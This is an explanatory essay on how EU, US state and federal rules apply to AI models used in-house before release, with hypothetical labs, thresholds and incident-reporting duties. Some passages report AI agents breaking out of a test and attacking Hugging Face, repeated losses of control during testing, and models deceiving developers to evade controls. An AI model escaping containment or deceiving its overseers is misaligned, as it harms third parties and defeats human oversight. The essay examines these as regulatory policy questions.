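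Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 53 requires the provider (the company that supplies the model under its own name) to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

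Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the Act's threshold of 10^25.

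The legal test is a capability trigger, based on whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, and critics consider compute a poor proxy for danger. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with test results, and the Commission can place a model in the tier even if its training compute was below the threshold. But the Commission doesn't accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the tier.

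### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, test a model and order its recall.

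| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 2 February 2025, with new bans on AI-made child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
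| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the office can now order access to the system and inspect the company's premises in the EU. The Omnibus changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but not the research exemptions.

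### Placing on the market and putting into service

One of the Act's two main decision points is "placing on the market", which means making an AI system or model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The provider doesn't have to charge for it, so a free download or access over the internet can count.

"Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for its first use, either to someone else or for the provider's "own use in the Union". A bank that builds a credit-scoring system and uses it only on its own customers has therefore put it into service, even though it never sold the system.

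The Act applies this second term to systems but not directly to general-purpose models. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the interface, tools and other software that make it usable. Much of the dispute about in-house use depends on this difference.

### The exemptions

Three provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", that someone has "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as the sole purpose.
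- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Tests in real-world conditions do not qualify.
- Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that its developer uses for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing it on the market.

The exemption in Article 2(6) can last for a model's whole life as long as the model's purpose never changes, while those in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) end when the product reaches a decision point.

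The reasons for the exemptions appear in a recital, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 25*, the law should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research. The exemptions also make practical sense, because a doctoral student may train dozens of small models and discard most of them, and a compliance file for each would protect nobody. As with the FDA's exclusion of drug discovery, this argument is strongest when a bad model harms only its developers.

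Under the recital, other AI systems that researchers use remain subject to the Act, so a chatbot doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it for research.

### A university's protein design model

Suppose a university laboratory trains a model to design proteins and uses it only for its own studies. Article 2(6) puts both the model and the proteins it designs outside the Act, because the laboratory made and uses the model solely for science.

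The answer is less clear if the university puts the model online and a pharmaceutical company downloads it. Some legal scholars argue that a public release ends the exemption, because the developer can no longer claim that science is the sole purpose. The university could reply that it has not placed anything on the market, since giving away a research model isn't a commercial activity. Under EU guidance on product law, whether it is commercial depends on the facts of each case, including how regularly a non-profit supplies such products and what it intends.

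The university would probably have no significant duties even if it lost both arguments. Protein design is not a high-risk use in Annex III. The model isn't general-purpose either, because it performs a narrow task and doesn't generate language or images. The European Commission gives the comparable example of a model for weather or physical systems, which isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations.

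Critics are therefore right that scientific tools go unwatched, but the research exemption is only part of the cause. Even if legislators deleted the exemption, Article 2(6), a dangerous protein design tool would still be in neither tier. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only in the areas already listed there, so a category for biological design tools would probably need new legislation. That category would also have to apply before release to cover what happens in the laboratory. For now, the EU plans to check DNA orders instead, through the proposed Biotech Act.

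### A drug company's molecule generator

The company that found the painkiller P-41 might build its own molecule generator and never sell it. Article 2(8) exempts the development work, but it stops applying once the company's chemists start using the finished system, because the Act counts a company's own use of a system as putting it into service. The company would then have to rely on Article 2(6) for an exemption, and it is debatable whether looking for a profitable drug is "scientific research and development".

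The Act doesn't define the phrase, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. The fullest treatment is *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) by Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats laboratory experiments under controlled conditions, with less than a tonne of a substance a year, as scientific research, and has a separate category for work on product development or scaling up production. By that standard, the generator looks product-oriented, at least once the company has chosen a drug to develop.

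EU data protection law supports the opposite reading, because it interprets scientific research broadly to include applied and privately funded work. The company could also argue that the recital is about research on AI products, whereas its own product is a medicine. Both readings seem reasonable, and a court could choose either.

Whether the exemption applies makes very little difference to the company's duties. If it doesn't apply, the company has put an AI system into service, but drug discovery isn't in Annex III, EU medicines law isn't among the product laws in Annex I, and the generator isn't a general-purpose model. The main remaining duty would be to support the AI literacy of the staff who use it, which leaves a coverage gap because that duty does nothing about a list of poisons.

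### A leading lab that uses an unreleased model

The stakes are higher for a lab that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and gives it to its own researchers, who use it to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. The lab may release the original model months later or never. Such a delay is not unusual. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023.

The case for leaving this model outside the Act begins with Article 2(1), under which the Act covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before then. Under Recital 97, a provider has no duties for a model it uses only in internal processes, as long as these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

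Pistillo thinks the Act is better read as covering most in-house use. His strongest argument also comes from Recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can do little research without access to code, computers and other tools, and with these it becomes part of a system. The lab puts that system into service when its staff start to use it, so the duties for general-purpose models begin then.

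The European Commission's guidelines repeat this rule. They also list internal use in processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties as an example of placing on the market. A lab could argue that its research isn't essential, because it could keep selling its existing models without that research. This argument gets weaker as the AI does more of the work on the next product.

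Article 2(6) is unlikely to help the lab much, because a general-purpose model is by design not made for a single purpose. The exemption covers "systems or models", so the lab might claim that the research system built around the model has only one purpose, but it would still have to show that the research was scientific and not product-oriented. Pistillo suggests that deliberately training a flawed model to study the flaw would qualify, while using AI to get more work out of the lab's chips would not. He concedes that the line is blurry. A discovery about how models learn may look like pure science until the lab builds its next product on it. The size of a project is also a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale.

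Pistillo notes that if in-house models fell outside the Act, it would cover weaker AI systems that companies use internally but not the most capable ones. This is a good reason to prefer his reading, but it doesn't prove that the legislators intended it. His argument also relies heavily on a recital, which can help to interpret an article but cannot override one.

Where a lab uses its model may matter more than any of this. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union", and a lab in California may keep its model in California. The Act does apply to foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, which could include research results that the lab sends to colleagues in Paris. But the lab could withhold the model and its results from European staff until release. That would be a fairly easy form of migration out of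 the Act's scope, and the riskiest research would stay where it was.

### How far the code of practice reaches back

The general-purpose AI code of practice gives providers a way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The code does not apply to the university's model or the drug company's generator, because neither is general-purpose.

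For models with systemic risk, the code applies well before release. According to Pistillo, signatories agree to assess risks during development and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also report how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and outline their plans to develop it further over the next six months.

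The European Commission interprets the AI Act to mean that a model's life begins with the main training run, and that the duty to manage systemic risk applies from then on. Providers should estimate the compute before the run starts. If they expect to cross 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the AI Office may learn of a model before it has been trained.

The duties extend back to training if the lab intends to sell the model in Europe. If it intends to keep the model to itself, they apply only if Pistillo or the Commission is right that the in-house use counts as placing the model on the market.

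The Commission reduces the uncertainty somewhat by treating everything a provider later develops from one main training run as the same model. The Act therefore seems to cover an unreleased, improved version of a model already on sale in Europe. It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model that comes from a new training run and is never released.

Duties that apply during development are also hard to reconcile with Article 3(63), under which a model still in development isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

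### Companies that modify another company's model

A company can also create a hazard by changing a model that somebody else built. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how further training, or fine-tuning, can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes by accident, or make the model more capable. It cites research on inexpensive improvements, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

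The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. Fine-tuning with 1 per cent of the original compute would take 3 × 10^23, about one thirty-third of that threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations.

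The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet this test. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without much paperwork. That is a reasonable aim, since Williams and colleagues count thousands of such developers, from individuals to multinationals. But the test measures how much work went into a change, not how dangerous the change is. A drug company that fine-tuned a large language model to propose toxic molecules would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

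The high-risk rules treat a change of purpose more strictly. Someone who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can become its provider without altering the model. Lenhart and colleagues mention a teacher who uses a language model to grade students. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would owe the full set of duties. From December 2027, that school could therefore have heavier duties under the Act than a company that strips the safeguards from a powerful model.

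Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to make original developers guard against harmful modifications, for instance by restricting what customers can change. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Relying on developers first makes sense for models that stay on the developer's computers, but it offers less protection once anyone can download a model, because the developer can no longer see or stop the changes. The case for regulating modifiers directly is stronger for downloadable models, although Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of harm from modified models.

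## State laws that cover large AI developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that train very large general-purpose AI models, and some of the duties begin before anyone outside the company can use the model. The three states largely avoid a question that arises under the EU's AI Act, where a lab's duties for a powerful model it keeps to itself depend on whether in-house use counts as placing the model on the market. The three state laws share a basic template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

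The laws partly follow the firm-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended in July 2025, two months before California enacted the first of these laws. But the states choose which firms to cover partly by training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor test.

### The argument for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument has four premises:

1. Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and it is getting worse.
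2. Some serious risks arise in training or in-house use, before any customer acts.
3. Some risks do not belong to any single model.
4. The firms that build the most advanced AI are few, easy to identify and slow to change.

They conclude that coverage should follow the firm, as it would under their $1 billion spending test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but they think training compute is failing as one. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although no research had found that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost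 certainly below the threshold but outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding.

Models of this kind also do better when they use more computing power on each answer. A company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then use 100 times the usual computing power per answer. The model would solve more hard problems, but its training compute would still be half the threshold.

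Training compute can be hard to count, too. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 covers the model only if the operations used to generate data count. Similar questions arise about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that states would answer these questions differently and that companies would adjust their compute counts to stay just below the threshold.

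The state laws partly address this criticism. In nearly identical words, all three count the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But they don't mention synthetic data, and they don't count the computing power that a company uses to run a model.

A rule on how a model is used comes too late for a danger that arises in training. Customers usually can't tell whether a model tends to deceive, and it may be deceiving them.

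Some risks don't belong to any single model. One example from Ball and Ramakrishnan is the theft of a valuable algorithm. They also imagine a developer that has both a very capable agent lacking dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has the data. An inspector who tested the models separately might reasonably pass both, but together they could help someone make a weapon. A rule about the developer's activities as a whole could require someone to consider the combination.

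**Firms as a stable target.** Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. They compare these firms to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, and contrast both with drug companies. A pill rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. The contrast is fair for risks to patients, but it overlooks the compounds a drug company abandons, whose danger depends on how the company stores and protects them.

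A rule that covers the firm also doesn't have to define a "new model". Developers adjust their models constantly, so a rule that applies at release must specify which adjustments make a model new. A covered firm could instead report at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it has found in the models it is training, storing or using.

The argument supports firm-wide duties more strongly than it supports a firm-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law with a compute trigger and firm-wide duties, which is roughly what the states have passed, would bring many of the same benefits and could be a "sensible, intermediate step".

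### Objections

One objection is that a firm could divide itself to stay below a spending threshold. A developer that spends $1.8 billion a year might set up two companies that spend $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking law, for instance, treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

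The state laws' revenue tests count the income of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it, so a lab can't escape the laws by training its models in one subsidiary and selling them through another. New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group acting in concert, which should stop two related companies from avoiding coverage by each doing half of the training. California's law has no such definition, so that arrangement might be easier to defend there.

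A harder objection to answer is that dangerous abilities could spread to developers too small for the law to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading firms would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For other developers, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous abilities, a second set of entity-based rules might work. If the abilities were everywhere, governments might have to restrict who could possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without international agreement. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure.

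This admission matters a great deal for biology and chemistry, where specialised models are already much smaller than the leading general-purpose ones. The gap therefore exists now, whether or not abilities spread further.

Some critics would rather define the perimeter by what a model can do than by how much compute was used to train it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute threshold can be a poor measure of the risk it is meant to address. An early version of SB 1047 tried to solve this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. California legislators later removed that test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. This excluded all models that cost less to train, including powerful ones that the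 earlier test could have covered.

But Bullock and colleagues also see advantages in compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts and others can check fairly easily. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. If a positive result in a weapons test brought a company under the law, the company could avoid the law by not running the test.

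That problem is serious when developers run their own tests for a specific danger. It is much less serious for tests of general ability, because companies already publish those scores to attract customers. The early version of SB 1047 relied on common general benchmarks, so it might have avoided most of the problem.

Other critics think the law should focus on how people use AI. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, argued that safety depends on the application, and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Governor Gavin Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047's requirements did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

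Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that such rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that could affect someone's access to a job, a loan or insurance. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

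HB 1709 seems to show only that legislators can draft a use-based rule badly. Such rules can be narrow, like a requirement to screen DNA orders, which applies to a physical step. The better objection to use-based rules is that they can apply too late. If a lab's own researchers discover something dangerous and a thief takes it, no rule on customers' use would have applied before the theft.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

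### Who the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The upper tier adds a revenue test:

large frontier developer = frontier developer + group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year

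The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds as California. New York first combined the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but its legislators replaced this with California's test. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

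Four hypothetical firms show how the two tests interact:

| Firm | Largest model (operations) | Group revenue last year | Annual spending on general AI research | Status under the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Well-funded lab with no product | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $2 billion | Frontier developer |
| Online retailer with a shopping assistant | 10^24 | $50 billion | $100 million | Not covered |
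| Ten-person biology company | 2 × 10^24 | $3 million | $0 | Not covered |

The revenue test keeps the heavier duties away from small companies, but it also exempts a lab that has no product and may use its model only in-house. Even the duties on in-house use would not apply to that lab, because they cover only large frontier developers. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover it. Spending is the better measure for hazards that arise before a sale, because a company spends money on research long before it earns any from the results.

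### What the laws require

When releasing a new model, every frontier developer must publish a short report of basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

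| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
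| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns and runs them and to pay for the law's administration. New York's regulator can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so it may be able to fill some gaps without new legislation.

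California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the version of Illinois's SB 315 that first passed the state Senate had the same limits as New York's. These penalties apply only to large developers, so the lab with no product would break the law if it hid an incident but would not face a fine.

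Developers largely write their own standards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 simply requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. In February 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

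The Illinois audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit mainly tests whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

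### In-house use before release

All three laws apply to large developers' in-house use of their models. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the danger that a model will get around oversight. In Illinois, auditors will check this part of the framework along with the rest.

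The company must also send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from in-house use, normally every three months. In California the company can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but New York and Illinois must agree to any change. The summaries are confidential.

This extends the perimeter upstream, because the duties do not depend on a sale or a release. But the state sees a summary of the company's own assessment only after the company has completed that assessment. None of the laws requires a company to get permission to use a model in-house.

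### A leading lab with a dangerous discovery

Suppose the leading lab gives an unreleased model to its chemists, who are looking for better battery materials. The model finds a simple way to make a new nerve agent from ordinary ingredients. The chemists save the result and tell their managers, but nobody outside the company knows.

The lab probably doesn't have to file an incident report. The laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

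- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

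The model followed instructions and nobody was hurt, so neither the 15-day nor the 72-hour deadline applies.

The discovery could still appear in a summary of in-house risks. The laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from the "storage" and "use" of a model, and they list expert-level help with a chemical weapon among those risks. If the lab assesses the danger, it must send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency, assuming the New York and Illinois laws apply to it. The summary might arrive nearly three months after the discovery, or later under another schedule. It wouldn't have to include the recipe, which is probably wise because any additional copy could be stolen.

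The lab could argue that even this duty does not apply, because the remaining danger comes from a saved document and no longer from the model. If a thief used the document in an attack a year later, it is unclear whether the attack would be an incident "involving a frontier model".

The recipients may also be unable to do much. Only New York's law expressly lets the office pass summaries of in-house risks to other government bodies. The corresponding provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. None of the three laws requires the lab to warn the police or the companies that sell the ingredients, although the lab might choose to tell federal officials who review models before release. A safety employee in California could take the matter to the Attorney General or a federal authority without losing legal protection. MultiState notes that New York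 dropped whistleblower protections from its final law.

The laws would be less likely to apply if the model had found a serious flaw in widely used software, because a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals stole the lab's notes and carried out the attack themselves, the damage could exceed $1 billion and still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

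### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but omits or removes them during training and experiments. If so, the models were more dangerous before release than after.

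SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and this attack took place on computers. The agents' behaviour might count as deception that got around OpenAI's controls, but that is reportable only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If nobody was hurt, none of these cases would be reportable as a loss of control.

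A shorter reporting deadline would have helped little at the start, because the deadline is counted only from when the developer discovers the incident or, in New York and Illinois, has good reason to believe it happened. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. Better monitoring inside OpenAI would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

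The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. These apply to businesses of any size and have no compute threshold, so they can cover conduct that an AI statute's definitions miss. But the state generally uses them after something has gone wrong, and the California Attorney General says OpenAI resisted requests for details. If developers had to report every serious loss of control, whether or not it injured anyone, the state would get that information earlier. Eighty reports seems manageable, although the law would have to exclude trivial cases.

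### A ten-person biology company

The biology company trains a protein model with 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold. The model designs a protein that appears to be a potent toxin. None of the three laws would require the company to report this to anyone.

Lowering the compute threshold alone would not change that, because a model that only designs proteins probably isn't a foundation model, whatever its size. Even if a drug company with $40 billion of revenue bought the biology company, the revenue test wouldn't matter until one of them trained a large enough general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would also miss the biology company, because the company spends too little and its research isn't aimed at general abilities.

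The company might instead download a leading general-purpose model and fine-tune it for biology. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the original developer's training run probably wouldn't count toward the biology company's total. Illinois's definition is slightly less clear, but it seems unlikely that the legislature meant to cover everyone who adapts a large model.

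The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. But the definitions are supposed to track the frontier and well-resourced developers, so these reviews are unlikely to extend the law to a ten-person company.

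President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a precedent for treating biology separately. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Bullock and colleagues describe. The company's model would have been 20 times over the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A state could revive the lower threshold, but that threshold would also cover university groups whose models pose little danger, and it would still be based on a model's size rather than what the model can do. A company of ten people might reasonably be asked to send the state a short report, but probably not to produce a full framework and undergo an annual audit.

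## US federal review of models before release

In 2026 the federal government began to review the most capable AI models shortly before their release. The executive order that created the review makes it voluntary. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and critics now doubt that a company could safely refuse a review. Even a compulsory review shortly before release would come late for hazards that arise during training and testing.

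### The June order

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

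The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's threshold is based only on a model's cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing toxins wouldn't cross it unless it was also good at hacking.

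An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to the president personally, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). An article in Just Security notes that the final version cut the period to 30 days and added a disclaimer. Under the disclaimer, section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Apart from being voluntary, the review closely resembles the requirement in Biden's revoked 2023 order, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out.

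The disclaimer limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but not under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers, including the power to control exports.

The order also created a clearinghouse, likewise voluntary, through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It covers flaws that AI finds, whether or not the model that found them is ever released.

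### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* (2026) describes it as a version of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone late that evening, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

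Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of so many users, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes a Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the government's stated grounds were a general concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible way around the model's safeguards.

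On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards. It wasn't clear at the time which changes had satisfied officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that the restored Fable 5 handed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model.

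OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June, at the government's request, it instead released them only to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

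### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Adam Conner argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models. A licensing system forbids an activity unless the government permits it. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

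Conner accepts that "no single step creates a licensing regime", but argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when it can be released to the public. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models matters most to this argument because it showed that a developer could be penalized. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to its competitor, and Conner doubts that such an agreement is meaningfully voluntary.

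Some commentators on the right agree. When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers by their research spending, predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

The evidence still consists of only two cases, both from before the White House finished the framework on 1 August. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government acted, whereas a licensing authority would normally decide before release. The government may also have had motives specific to Anthropic, because the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February. Conner himself thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

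Other developers that can't tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic or enforcing a safety standard have good reason to get approval before release either way. "Licensing in practice" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treated the two companies that summer. It less clearly describes a stable system, because there is no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal.

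### Release as the decision point

The government's 30 days of access come just before a model's planned release to the developer's trusted partners. If the developer keeps the model for its own researchers, no release is planned and the period never begins.

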